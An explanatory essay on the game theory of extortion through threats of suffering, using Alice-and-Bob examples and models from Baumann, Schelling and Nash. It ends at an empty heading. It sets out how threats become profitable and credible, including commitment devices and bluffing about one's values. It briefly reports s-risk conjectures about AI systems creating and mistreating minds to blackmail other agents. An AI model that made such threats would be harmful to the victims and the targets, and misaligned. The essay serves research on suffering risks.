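# How differences in the value placed on suffering make extortion attractive

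## What is extortion, and how can suffering be used for it?

Extortion means demanding something from another party by threatening to make them worse off than if the threatener had left them alone. Familiar cases involve threats to hurt someone, damage their property or reveal their secrets. Writers on ethics and on the long-term future have described another kind, in which the threatener demands something from one party by threatening to make a third party suffer, and chooses a target who would hate to see that happen.

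William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give an example in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay on whether people with different moral views could reach a good future by bargaining. Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can therefore threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he does not value. Bob loses the resources if he gives in, and the animals suffer if he refuses and she carries out the threat. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

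Alice is the threatener, Bob is the target from whom she wants a concession, and the animals are the victims. In a street robbery the target and the victim are the same person, but here the victims own nothing that Alice wants and can neither comply nor refuse. Alice does not have to get past Bob's locks or even know where he lives, because any animals will do. She can also keep threatening more animals if she can afford them, whereas a robber can take only what Bob has.

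### The sequence of moves

Tobias Baumann, who writes on risks of future suffering, sets out the order of play in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. The threatener first decides whether to make a threat, and how large a one. The target then gives in or refuses. Last, the threatener carries out the threat or lets it drop. In his illustration Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and care only about their own money. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500 to press, and she demands $1,000 for leaving it alone. The possible endings are these:

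| Course of events | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice does nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and threatens him with $10,000 of harm. The execution cost, or what Alice would spend to carry out the threat, is $500. The harm is twenty times the execution cost, and this ratio matters a lot to whether a threat is profitable.

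The last two rows show Alice's main difficulty. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button gains her nothing and costs her $500. Bob has a reason to pay only if he expects her to press it anyway, so she needs some arrangement that makes others expect her to do what she said even when it leaves her worse off. Game theorists call this a credible commitment. She also needs Bob to believe that she will leave the button alone once he has paid and will not come back next week for another $1,000. A threatener known for pure malice would have trouble collecting anything, because victims would expect to be harmed even if they paid.

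Baumann leaves out the cost of making a threat, as distinct from carrying it out. That cost could matter in the case of Alice and the animals, since she may have to buy the animals and find somewhere to keep them before Bob takes her seriously.

### Utility, its zero and its scale

The button is easy to analyse because the stakes are in dollars. Bob loses no money when Alice hurts the animals, so analysing that case requires a broader measure of how well or badly things go for him. Economists and decision theorists use utility, which assigns each outcome a number such that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers and, when outcomes are uncertain, gambles with a higher expected number. Utility covers everything the agent cares about, so the animals' pain lowers Bob's utility even though he doesn't feel it.

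Suppose Bob's utility is his wealth in dollars minus 50 for every mistreated animal, while Alice's is just her wealth in dollars. If we multiply all of Bob's utilities by a thousand and then add a million to each, he will still make the same choices, because the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them have not changed. In general, if a function *u* describes an agent's preferences, then so does *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*. Similarly, converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit shifts the zero and makes each degree smaller, but doesn't change the temperature being measured.

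Since the zero is arbitrary, saying that a threat would push Bob "below zero" is meaningless. Bob can only be worse off relative to some other outcome, and a definition of extortion has to specify that outcome.

The scale is arbitrary too, which matters when we say that one agent minds suffering more than another. A theorist could make Bob's aversion look a thousand times larger by changing the units. But the rate at which Bob trades one thing against another stays the same in any units, and he would give up to $50 to spare one animal. The harm in a threat is therefore best measured by what the target would give up to prevent it. If Alice threatens to mistreat 200 animals, the harm to Bob is $10,000. If carrying out the threat would cost her $500, this is the button game again, with animals in place of money.

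"Minding more", on this measure, describes what an agent would give up, and it is a poor guide to how strongly the agent feels. Someone with less money than Bob might be just as distressed but able to offer only a dollar for each animal.

### Trade, extortion and retaliation

The second and fourth rows of the table show that both Alice and Bob prefer the payment to the button. In that respect, *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, extortion has the same payoff structure as haggling over a sale. Baumann distinguishes the two by comparing each with a "default option". In trade, the parties change what they do in a way that leaves both better off than the default. In extortion, one party threatens to make the other worse off than the default unless it receives something, and carrying out the threat usually hurts the threatener too, or at least does not help. Retaliation also hurts both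 sides, but it responds to an uncooperative or harmful act. If Bob had a second button that destroyed $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and promised to press it only if she pressed hers, he would be threatening retaliation, because his only demand would be that she leave him alone.

Whether a payment is trade or extortion can depend on why the harm was created. Suppose Alice keeps hens in cramped cages because that is the cheapest way to produce eggs, and Bob pays her to give them more room. Both are better off, and nobody has made a threat. Forethought describes such bargains as a large potential source of good, and observes that the best ones arise when one side cares far more about an outcome than the other. Now suppose Alice has no interest in eggs and bought the hens only because she had heard that Bob would pay to help them. This is extortion, even though Bob makes the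 same payment and the hens get the same treatment. Because Bob cares about the hens far more than Alice does, he can buy them a better life cheaply, but she can also use their suffering to extort him.

Whether Alice is extorting Bob depends on what she would have done if he had not been there to pay. Bob usually cannot observe that, and Alice has a motive to misreport it. Even an honest egg farmer, once she knows Bob would pay her to treat her hens better, gains by exaggerating how badly she was going to treat them.

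People can dispute the baseline even when everybody knows the facts. Baumann concedes that the "default option" is vague, and suggests that it might mean what an agent would have done if it were "just maximizing your own utility". Taken literally, this definition fails, because an agent that can profit from a threat maximises its utility by making one. The definition has to exclude anything the agent does to influence the other side. Put more plainly, the baseline is what would have happened if the threatener had left the target alone.

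One hard case Baumann raises is a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. A pure egoist would by default walk past, and the state threatens to make him worse off than that unless he gives up his time, so the law is technically extortion. Hardly anybody sees it that way, and Baumann notes that the law can also be read as a trade, in which each citizen accepts a duty to rescue others in return for the prospect of being rescued. The law is extortion if the baseline is what this bystander would do today with nobody threatening him, and a trade if the baseline is a whole society without the law, but no fact about anybody's utility settles which baseline is right.

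He proposes asking whether a practice leaves the average agent better or worse off than if the practice did not exist. Rescue laws pass this test and ransom demands fail it, which roughly fits most people's attitudes. The test is weaker when suffering is the means of extortion. If Bob is one of a handful of people who care about animals, the average person loses very little when Alice threatens him, and the animals may not count in the average at all because they don't bargain with anyone. Averaging also requires a common scale for different agents' utilities, and there isn't one. Still, only borderline cases are hard to classify. If Alice buys hens solely to threaten Bob, she is extorting him on any of these baselines.

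### From one farm to s-risks

The researchers who studied this kind of extortion were concerned with suffering on a much larger scale. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adopts David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's definition of a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of events that "bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) requires that the suffering vastly exceed all that has existed on Earth so far. Even present-day factory farming, which kills around 70 billion land animals a year, falls well short of that standard.

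Suffering could reach such a scale if future technology could run great numbers of minds on computers, and if those minds could suffer, which DiGiovanni acknowledges is philosophically controversial. A threatener could then create victims instead of having to find them. Sotala and Gloor mention that a superintelligent AI might create minds and mistreat them, or threaten to, to blackmail other agents.

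In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) sorts these risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing another goal, as the misery of caged hens is a side effect of producing cheap eggs. Natural s-risks, which he models on the suffering of wild animals, involve no powerful agent. Agential s-risks arise when an agent "actively and intentionally wants to cause harm". His main examples are sadism, hatred and vengeance, but he adds that agents in an escalating conflict might threaten worst-case outcomes to make the other side yield.

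Extortion doesn't quite fit that last group. Alice wants Bob's money and has no wish to hurt animals. She would rather he paid, which would save her the expense of carrying out the threat. Her case fits better under DiGiovanni's wording, in which an s-risk is agential if an intelligent being causes it intentionally. He describes AI systems with different goals that fail to reach a compromise and then create something terrible as a tactic, even though none of them wants it for its own sake.

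Few agents are likely to value suffering as such, but DiGiovanni remarks that most of the goals an agent could have would leave it indifferent to suffering. If indifference is enough to make an agent willing to threaten suffering, far more agents might be dangerous than the few that value it. DiGiovanni also gives a reason for doubt, which is that all the parties to such a conflict would have an incentive to avoid an outcome that each of them regrets.

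### How threats entered the discussion

Threats were a fairly late addition to thinking about future suffering. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) set out some scenarios in which space colonisation could multiply suffering. He named the spread of wild animals, sentient simulations, suffering computer subroutines and unforeseen "black swans", but not extortion. By 2016 extortion had begun to appear. The remark about blackmail in Sotala and Gloor's paper comes from a section that reprints work Gloor published that year. Elsewhere in the paper, they raise the possibility that whole civilisations might create suffering to extort agents who care about reducing it.

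Also in 2016, Caspar Oesterheld proposed giving an agent a harmless extra goal for threats to aim at, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. He made the proposal in unpublished work at the Center, a research group concerned with s-risks. Baumann published the first post on the idea in 2017 and coined the name "surrogate goals". He did more to make threats a subject in their own right than those who had mentioned them before him. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, he called agents that threaten harm, whether to extort or in an escalating conflict, "an important form of agential s-risks", and in companion essays he worked out when such threats are feasible. The Center still works on the problem. Its 2026 research agenda deals with powerful AI systems that might commit themselves to a course of action in ways others can check.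 This ability could help them cooperate or lock them into incompatible demands.

The published literature is small, partly because people hesitate to circulate their research. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that learning about threats can sometimes make threats more likely, and they add that they have not studied the issue in depth themselves. The lack of published rebuttals is therefore weak evidence that the arguments are sound.

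The animals example suggests that a difference in how much two agents mind suffering is itself a cause of extortion. Suppose two pairs of agents are alike in wealth, scruples and ability to commit themselves. In one pair both agents mind suffering equally, and in the other only the potential target does. If the difference is a cause, extortion should be more likely in the second pair. Baumann's button example shows that extortion can also happen without this difference, since Alice could hold Bob's $10,000 hostage even if they felt the same about suffering. The difference might make threats possible or profitable where they otherwise would not be, or it might only determine what an agent who was going to extort anyway chooses to threaten.

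## How does a difference in values make a threat pay?

Indifference to suffering can make extortion more common only if it affects whether threats pay. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann examines what makes a threat pay, again using Alice's button. The demand (*D*) is $1,000, the harm to Bob (*H*) is $10,000, and the cost of carrying out the threat (*C*) is $500. Baumann forms three ratios from these amounts and sets a rough condition on each.

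### Baumann's three ratios

The ratio *r*₁ compares what Alice stands to win with what she stands to lose. She wins $1,000 if Bob pays, and loses $500 if he refuses and she presses the button:

*r*₁ = *D*/*C* = 1,000/500 = 2

Baumann expects extortion to work better when this ratio is high. If the button destroyed $5,000 of Alice's own money, *r*₁ would be 0.2, and she would risk $5 for every dollar she hoped to collect.

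The ratio *r*₂ describes Bob's choice. Paying costs him $1,000. If he refuses and Alice presses the button he loses $10,000, so paying saves him the other $9,000:

*r*₂ = *D*/(*H* − *D*) = 1,000/9,000 ≈ 0.11

When this ratio is low, Bob gives up little compared with what he saves. If Alice demanded only $10, *r*₂ would be about 0.001, and Baumann thinks Bob might pay to remove the danger. If she demanded $9,000, *r*₂ would be 9, and Bob would have little reason to pay because he would lose nearly everything either way.

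The threat ratio *t* compares the harm to Bob with what it costs Alice to inflict it:

*t* = *H*/*C* = 10,000/500 = 20

Baumann imagines that the button also destroys all of Alice's money, so that *t* falls to 1. He thinks the threat would then lack credibility, because carrying it out would hurt Alice as much as Bob, but he sees "no fundamental obstacle" to it working.

| Ratio | Formula | Value for Alice's threat | Baumann's condition |
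|---|---|---|---|
| *r*₁ | *D*/*C* | 2 | above 1 |
| *r*₂ | *D*/(*H* − *D*) | 0.11 | below 1 |
| *t* | *H*/*C* | 20 | above 1 |

These are rules of thumb, which Baumann supports with examples and intuition. He also claims that extortion is infeasible if any of the three ratios is unfavourable.

The same numbers apply to Alice's threat to mistreat 200 animals, each of which Bob would pay up to $50 to spare. *t* is high with the button because only Bob's money is at risk, and with the animals because only Bob would be distressed. If Alice minded the animals' pain too, her distress would add to the execution cost and *t* would fall. A difference in values therefore helps a threatener by keeping *C* low while *H* is high, and how much it helps depends on how much a high *t* is worth.

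### The threat ratio needs a common unit

*r*₁ is a ratio of two changes in Alice's utility, and *r*₂ is a ratio of two changes in Bob's, so rescaling either agent's utilities changes neither ratio. But *t* divides a change in Bob's utility by a change in Alice's. If we multiply Bob's utilities by a thousand and leave Alice's alone, *t* rises from 20 to 20,000.

Baumann sets both agents' utilities to zero in the case where nothing happens, but this doesn't give them a common unit. Without one, his condition that a threat must reduce the target's utility more than the threatener's has no meaning.

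Dollars are the obvious unit for the button, and willingness to pay lets us use them for the animals too. But *t* can change with the unit. Suppose Alice would do an extra hour's work for $10, while Bob would want $100. Measured in hours of work, Alice's loss from pressing the button is 50 and Bob's is 100, so *t* is only 2. Both values of *t* are correct, but dollars are more useful here because Alice is demanding dollars and receives every dollar Bob pays. If Bob were certain that Alice would press the button, he would pay up to $10,000 to stop her, so in dollars *t* is the most she could hope to collect for each dollar that pressing it would cost her.

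### Two of the conditions imply the third

Baumann treats the three ratios as separate hurdles, but he builds them from only three amounts. If every dollar Bob gives up is a dollar Alice gains, any two of the ratios determine the third. Adding 1 to *r*₂ gives *H*/(*H* − *D*), and dividing that by *r*₂ gives *H*/*D*. Multiplying by *r*₁, which is *D*/*C*, cancels the demand:

*t* = *r*₁(1 + *r*₂)/*r*₂ = *H*/*C*

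The condition on *r*₁ requires the demand to be larger than the execution cost, and the condition on *r*₂ requires the demand to be less than half the harm. A demand can satisfy both only if the execution cost is less than half the harm, which means that *t* is above 2. Any threat that meets both conditions therefore also meets the requirement that *t* exceed 1.

This weakens Baumann's claim that each ratio can make a threat fail by itself. In his example of a button that ruins Alice as well as Bob, she would be risking $10,000 to win $1,000, so *r*₁ is only 0.1 and the threat already fails. Raising her demand would not help, because Bob would never pay more than the $10,000 he stands to lose. Baumann's other example is the Cold War, when neither nuclear power could sensibly demand money from the other. He says that *t* was large and *r*₂ small, but *r*₁ was too small because the threatener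 had so much to lose. But it had so much to lose because the other side would retaliate. Retaliation is part of the cost of carrying out the threat, so it lowers *t* too, and Baumann counts it in both ratios in *Factors of extortion scenarios*.

The threat ratio is still useful because Alice can compare *H* with *C* as soon as she finds the button, whereas *r*₁ and *r*₂ depend on how much she demands. With *t* at 20, any demand between $500 and $5,000 meets both of the other conditions. If pressing the button cost her $4,000, *t* would be 2.5 and only a demand between $4,000 and $5,000 would meet them.

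The algebra fails when the payment is worth more to one side than to the other. Baumann imagines that Bob's only wealth is a PhD, and that Alice's button would annul it and erase his memory of it. Bob might give a great deal to keep his PhD, but he has nothing Alice can use, so *r*₁ is zero however high *t* is. The payment can also be worth more to Alice. Suppose Bob owns a web domain worth $100 to him and $2,000 to her, and she demands it by threatening $1,000 of harm that would cost her $1,500 to inflict. Then *r*₁ is 1.33 and *r*₂ is 0.11, which both meet Baumann's conditions, while *t* is only 0.67. Alice has little reason to make such a threat, though, because Bob would sell her the domain for anything over $100, and she would be risking $1,500 to try to avoid paying him.

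### How likely does payment have to be?

Baumann doesn't derive his cut-offs, but we can make sense of them by asking what odds each side needs. Let *p* be Alice's estimate of the chance that Bob will pay, and suppose that she will certainly press the button if he refuses. On average she gains *pD* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*. The threat pays when

*p* > *C*/(*D* + *C*) = 1/(1 + *r*₁)

For a demand of $1,000 the threshold is one third. Alice can expect to profit even if she thinks that Bob will probably refuse.

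Let *q* be the probability Bob assigns to Alice pressing the button if he refuses. His expected loss from refusing is *qH*, so he does better to pay when *q* is above *D*/*H*, which equals *r*₂/(1 + *r*₂). This threshold is 10% for a demand of $1,000 and 90% for a demand of $9,000.

Baumann's cut-offs correspond to even odds. When *r*₁ is 1, Alice breaks even if Bob is as likely to pay as to refuse, and when *r*₂ is 1, Bob is indifferent if Alice is as likely to press the button as not. At other odds, the break-even ratios are different. A threatener whose targets usually pay can profit when *r*₁ is well below 1, and one whose targets usually refuse can lose money even when it is 5.

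Alice can also choose her demand. The most she could get Bob to pay is just under $10,000, and putting *H* in place of *D* gives the lowest chance of payment at which any demand could be worthwhile:

*p* > *C*/(*H* + *C*) = 1/(1 + *t*)

When *t* is 20, this is 1/21, or about 5%. If Alice thinks Bob is less likely than that to pay, she can't profit from the threat with any demand he would be better off meeting. The threshold is the same if both of them know that she would press the button only with probability *q*. Bob would then pay at most *qH* instead of *H*, and Alice would lose *qC* on average if he refused, so *q* cancels out.

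The 5% figure is too favorable to Alice, because it is based on the assumption that Bob is as likely to pay $9,900 as $100. More realistically, suppose Alice has no idea how seriously Bob takes her, and treats every value of *q* from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance that he pays is then 1 − *D*/*H*, or 90% for a demand of $1,000 and 10% for a demand of $9,000. Her average profit is $850 on the smaller demand and $450 on the larger. Her average profit is highest, at about $2,256, when she demands (*H* − *C*)/2, here $4,750. Bob pays that amount slightly more than half the time.

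Under this assumption, some demand is profitable whenever *H* is greater than *C*, that is, whenever *t* is above 1. Baumann's condition on *t* is therefore exactly right by itself here, although it adds nothing to his other two, and his condition on *r*₁ is too strict. For example, if pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, her best demand would be $2,500, and *r*₁ would be only 0.5. Bob would still pay three times out of four, leaving her $625 ahead on average.

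Baumann left open how large a threat an extortionist would choose to make. A larger threat gives Bob more reason to pay, but it costs Alice more to carry out if he refuses. Each animal she mistreats costs her $2.50, so threatening 100 animals instead of 200 halves both the harm and the execution cost, and *t* stays at 20. If she still demands $1,000, *r*₁ doubles to 4 and the chance of payment she needs falls from a third to a fifth. But *r*₂ rises from 0.11 to 0.25, so Bob has to be more confident that she will carry out the threat before he will pay.

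The economist Thomas Schelling seems to disagree. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he held that a threat meant to deter someone is never too large unless its size makes it hard to believe, because a threat that works is never carried out. He is right if success is certain, but an extortionist who expects some targets to refuse has to account for the losses from those failures.

### Getting Bob to believe it

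All these calculations assume that Alice might press the button after Bob refuses, even though doing so would only cost her money. If she can't credibly commit to pressing it, Bob expects her to back down, so he refuses. Alice foresees this and doesn't threaten him. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) concluded that people who can't bind themselves to carry out a threat can't extract any money with it if carrying it out is costly.

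A very low execution cost doesn't solve the problem. If the button cost Alice $1 to press, *t* would be 10,000 and she would still prefer to keep her dollar. If it cost nothing, she would be indifferent, and even a slight wish to be taken seriously next time or fear of getting caught would decide whether she pressed it. Not caring about suffering can make an agent nearly indifferent to carrying out a threat, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to cause suffering.

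If pressing the button earned Alice $500, Bob would believe her threat, but she would still want to press it after he paid. Shavell and Spier find that the success of such threats depends on whether the threatener can repeat them after a payment. They also find that if the dealings last for a fixed number of rounds, the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries out the threat. In the last round, Alice gains by pressing the button whether or not Bob pays, so he keeps his money. Paying in the round before would only delay the harm briefly, so he doesn't pay then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

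An extortionist who would lose something by carrying out her threat has to change her incentives in advance, in a way the target can see. In Schelling's account, the threatener wants to be bound because the threat itself gets results, and "the more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment". She can stake her reputation on following through. She can hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who loses nothing by doing so. She can also pretend to want revenge so badly that she doesn't care what she loses, though Schelling thinks this comes most easily to people who really are vengeful.

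Once a threatener has a means of commitment, such as a contract with a third party, a low execution cost *C* makes it easier to use. Suppose Alice agrees to forfeit $600 to Carol if Bob refuses and she doesn't press the button. If Bob refuses, pressing it costs her $500 and holding back costs her $600, so she presses it. Any penalty above $500 would work. If pressing the button cost $5,000, she would have to put more than $5,000 at stake, and she might not have anyone who would hold her to it. Similarly, a modest reputation can support a threat only if the threat is cheap to carry out.

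Contracts like this are weaker than they look because, as Schelling noticed, the threatened party can pay the third party to release the threatener. Carol gets nothing if Alice presses the button, so she would probably cancel the contract for $50. If Bob refused Alice's demand, either he or Alice would gladly pay that. If Bob expects this, he has no reason to give in. The contract binds Alice only if nobody can reach Carol in time, or if Carol's business depends on never renegotiating. Schelling remarked that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and most methods they try are ambiguous or only occasionally available. The AI systems that the Center on Long-Term Risk studies might have better methods.

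Schelling also suggested dividing a threat into a series of smaller ones. The threatener has a better reason to carry out the first few than to carry out a single large threat, because each one shows the target that she means the rest. Alice could do this with her threat against the animals, but not with her button, which destroys all of Bob's money at once. She could mistreat ten animals every week until he pays, which would cost her $25 a week and would be as bad for Bob as losing $500 a week. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions threats that can't be partly carried out during the conflict, because the threatener could act on them only in the distant future, long after it is over.

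Schelling's first suggestion for a threatener who cannot commit herself was to bluff, by persuading the target that she would lose little or nothing by carrying out the threat. This bluff is easier when the threat is to cause suffering, because values are hard to observe. An agent who would hate to hurt animals can claim not to care about them. If the agent really doesn't care, it doesn't need to lie about this, but it still needs a reason to spend the $500.

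Reputation can change the payoffs for both sides. If pressing the button makes Alice's next victim more likely to pay, pressing it costs her less than $500 overall. But people who see her press it may refuse to deal with her, and Baumann expects that reputational effects usually hurt the threatener on balance. For Bob, the main danger is that paying invites more demands. If he thinks paying Alice $1,000 will lead nine other people to demand the same, giving in would cost him as much as the button would, and he may do better to refuse everyone.

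### Nash's model of bargaining with threats

So far Alice has named a price and Bob has accepted or refused it. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends John Nash's earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which both sides can commit themselves to threats but still have to negotiate the payment. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, summarise the model as a game in two stages. In the first, each player independently chooses what to do if the talks fail, and these two choices fix the "disagreement point". In the second, the players reach the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over that point. Each player chooses a threat with the second stage in mind, because a disagreement point that is relatively worse for the other side gets the player a better settlement.

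The result is simple when the players can pay each other in money that both value equally. If Alice has bound herself to press the button should the talks fail, failure would cost her $500 and Bob $10,000. An agreement not to press it saves them $10,500 between them. Maximising the product of the gains means splitting that sum equally, so each of them ends up $5,250 better off than if the talks had failed. For Alice that is $4,750 more than if she had never made a threat, and for Bob it is $4,750 less. In general the payment is

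(*H* − *C*)/2

In *Cooperative Strategic Games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) give a formula that leads to the same answer, and they credit it to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. Let *s* be the largest total the two players can reach, and let *d* be the largest lead over the second player that the first can guarantee. The first player gets (*s* + *d*)/2 and the second gets (*s* − *d*)/2. Measured from the situation without a threat, *s* is zero, because leaving the button alone creates no wealth. Alice, the first player, can finish $9,500 ahead of Bob by pressing it, so *d* is $9,500 and her share is $4,750.

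This was also Alice's best demand when she had no idea how seriously Bob took her, although the two calculations make quite different assumptions. In Nash's model, Bob knows that Alice has bound herself, and he always pays. In the earlier calculation, she made a single demand and Bob refused it almost half the time.

The payment in Nash's model depends on the difference between the harm and the execution cost, while the lowest tolerable chance of payment depends on their ratio. The two measures can rank threats in opposite orders:

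| Threat | *H* | *C* | *t* | Chance of payment below which no demand is profitable | Payment in Nash's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's original button | $10,000 | $500 | 20 | 4.8% | $4,750 |
| A button that costs more to press | $10,000 | $2,500 | 4 | 20% | $3,750 |
| A button that does little harm | $1,000 | $10 | 100 | 1% | $495 |
| A button that ruins both of them | $10,000 | $10,000 | 1 | 50% | $0 |

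An extortionist who threatens thousands of strangers and expects most of them to ignore her would want the button that does little harm, because it can be profitable even if 98 people in 100 refuse. An extortionist who has a single wealthy target, and who can make it certain that she will carry out her threat, would prefer any button that does $10,000 of harm, unless pressing it costs her nearly that much. The bottom row shows that a threat is worth nothing in Nash's model once it hurts the threatener as much as the target, so a threat again has value exactly when Baumann's condition that *t* exceed 1 is met.

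Schelling denied that there is any such boundary. A driver, he pointed out, may get his way by threatening to smash an old car with a new one, even though he would suffer more damage than he caused. The two writers disagree because they let the threatener commit to different things. Schelling's driver commits to his terms as well as his threat, so the other driver can only yield or crash. If Alice could do that, and Bob fully believed her, she could take almost all of his $10,000, however much she wanted to avoid pressing the button. In Nash's model she commits to the threat but not to a price, so Bob can use her reluctance to press the button to bargain for a lower one. The equal split also assumes that neither of them is the better negotiator.

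Nash assumed that players carry out their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, relax this assumption in a model where two equally patient players deal with each other repeatedly until they reach an agreement. Each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type who follows a fixed strategy regardless of the consequences. Ordinary players can profit by imitating a stubborn type, which leads to a war of attrition where each waits for the other to concede. As the chance that a player is stubborn shrinks towards zero, the division approaches the one in Nash's model. A player can secure almost that share by always demanding it and carrying out Nash's recommended threat in every round until the other concedes. Abreu and Pearce say that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in this repeated setting than in Nash's.

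The result would apply more naturally to Alice's weekly mistreatment of ten animals than to her button, which she can use only once. It also requires that the players be able to sign an enforceable contract when they settle, since many outcomes are possible without one. This requirement is hard to meet in extortion, because few courts would hold Bob to a promise to keep paying or award him damages if Alice went back to hurting animals.

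Kohlberg and Neyman extend Nash's approach to larger groups. In one of their examples, a large number of people can produce something only if a regulator approves, and the regulator's power to refuse is worth about 25% of the total output. If refusing without a good reason carries an expected punishment equal to a fraction *c* of the lost output, the value of the position shrinks by a factor of (1 − *c*)². A punishment worth half the lost output cuts it from 25% to about 6%. Since *c* is the regulator's expected loss from refusing divided by the harm refusing does, it is the inverse of the threat ratio *t*. A *t* of 20 would leave the position worth about 22.6% of the output.

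The first increases in *t* therefore raise the payment most. In the two-person game, the payment is a fraction (1 − 1/*t*)/2 of the harm. Raising *t* from 1 to 2 lifts that fraction from 0 to 25%, and raising it from 2 to 20 lifts it to 47.5%. Even if Alice lost nothing by carrying out the threat, she would get only 50%. Once her loss is a small part of the harm, she gains very little by reducing it further, and can collect much more only by threatening something that Bob minds more.

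## Do threats become more attractive the further apart two agents' values are?

Alice can threaten 200 animals for only $500 because she doesn't mind what happens to them. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann infers that if most people shared many values, any given threat would be more likely to hurt the threatener too. The threat ratio *t* would then fall, making threats less attractive. He doesn't say how much the two sides would need to have in common.

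### A model of shared concern

Baumann gives no formula for this effect, but a simple one captures his idea. Suppose Alice's execution cost has two parts. One is *K*, the resources she spends, which is $500 here. The other is her own distress at the harm, which we can write as a fraction α of what Bob would pay to prevent it:

*C* = *K* + α*H*

If α is 0, she is indifferent. If α is 1, she would give up as much as Bob to spare the animals. If α is 0.1, she would give up $5 for each animal, compared with Bob's $50. The threat ratio becomes

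*t* = *H*/(*K* + α*H*)

With *K* fixed at $500, this gives the following values:

| Shared concern (α) | *t* for $10,000 of harm | *t* for $1,000,000 of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 16.7 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 9.95 |
| 1 | 0.95 | just under 1 |

*t* cannot exceed 1/α, however large the harm. If Alice cares a tenth as much as Bob does about suffering, she can't do more than ten times as much harm to him as to herself, even if pressing the button has no other downside for her.

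Shared concern halves *t* when α equals *K*/*H*, which is 5% of Bob's concern for the smaller threat and 0.05% for the larger one. A concern too weak to have much effect on Alice's decision about 200 animals could therefore make up most of the cost of a much bigger threat.

A little shared concern deters Alice much more when she thinks Bob is unlikely to pay than when she is sure he will. If she is indifferent, the million-dollar threat could be worth making even with a 0.05% chance of payment. With α at 0.1, she needs a chance of at least 9%, so she can no longer profit by threatening thousands of strangers and hoping that a few pay. But in Nash's model, where Bob always pays, the payment falls only from $499,750 to $449,750.

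Caring about suffering also makes it harder for Alice to commit to her threat. When she was indifferent, a contract to forfeit $600 to Carol was enough to make her press the button. With α at 0.1, she would need to stake more than $1,500 for the smaller threat and more than $100,500 for the larger one.

### Where the model needs changing

A fixed *K* suits a button, but it doesn't suit animals, which Alice has to buy and house. Each one costs her $2.50 and is worth $50 to Bob, so *K* is always 5% of *H*, and the formula becomes

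*t* = 1/(0.05 + α)

Now *t* is 20 for an indifferent Alice and 6.7 for one with a tenth of Bob's concern, whether she threatens 200 animals or 20,000. Baumann also assumes that *t* stays the same as a threat grows. Under this assumption, shared concern discourages large threats no more than small ones.

A difference in values matters more when harm is cheap to cause. Suppose new technology cuts the cost of causing a dollar's worth of harm from five cents to a hundredth of a cent. The threat ratio rises from 20 to 10,000 for a threatener who is indifferent to the harm, but only from 6.7 to 9.99 for one who cares a tenth as much about it as the target does. Threats involving minds that run on computers might have both a one-time cost for writing the program and a computing cost for each mind.

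The cap of 1/α also depends on Alice's concern growing in proportion to Bob's. Suppose she would pay a tenth of what he would, but never more than $2,000 in total. This limit makes no difference for $10,000 of harm, but for $1,000,000 of harm her execution cost is only $2,500, so *t* is 400 instead of 9.95. Forethought distinguishes moral views on which there is a limit to how bad things can get from views on which there is none. If Alice holds the first kind of view and Bob the second, they might agree about every farm in the country but disagree greatly about a trillion animals.

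MacAskill and Moorhouse give another reason not to rely on present agreement. People who think that only pleasure matters and people who think that satisfying preferences matters both value good health, because it helps with both. As technology lets people pursue exactly what they value, the lives they aim for could become very different. The essay makes this point about whether people will come to share a moral view, but it also applies to threats. Nearly everyone minds the injuries that people can inflict today, but a future threatener might be able to choose from many harms that only her target minds. The α in the formula is specific to one harm, so it can be zero even when two agents agree about almost everything else.

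Threats can be attractive even between agents who hold the same moral theory. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) discusses two women who both believe a person should give special weight to her own family, so Mary favours Mary's family and Susan favours Susan's. If neither cares about the other's relatives, each could threaten them with α at zero. The same was true of Baumann's original button, since Alice and Bob both cared only about their own money. Shared values reduce *t* only if both agents care about the same victims.

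Conversely, α can be low even when two people care equally. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, compares Norwegians, who pay to protect the Amazon, with Brazilian farmers who could profit by clearing it. He suggests that the farmers may value the forest too, but give it less weight relative to income because they are poorer. Alice might likewise love animals as much as Bob does, but offer a tenth as much to spare them because she has little money. Her love of animals lowers *t* less than Bob might hope, because a desperate person may do something she would hate.

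A difference in values can also make the payment more useful to the threatener. In Forethought's example, Alice spends Bob's money on things that he doesn't value. If she valued what he would have done with $1,000 at $600, his payment would gain her only $400, and she would be risking $500 to get it. Two agents who want exactly the same things for the world gain nothing by taking each other's money, but two egoists do, no matter how similar their tastes are.

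### Indifference and spite

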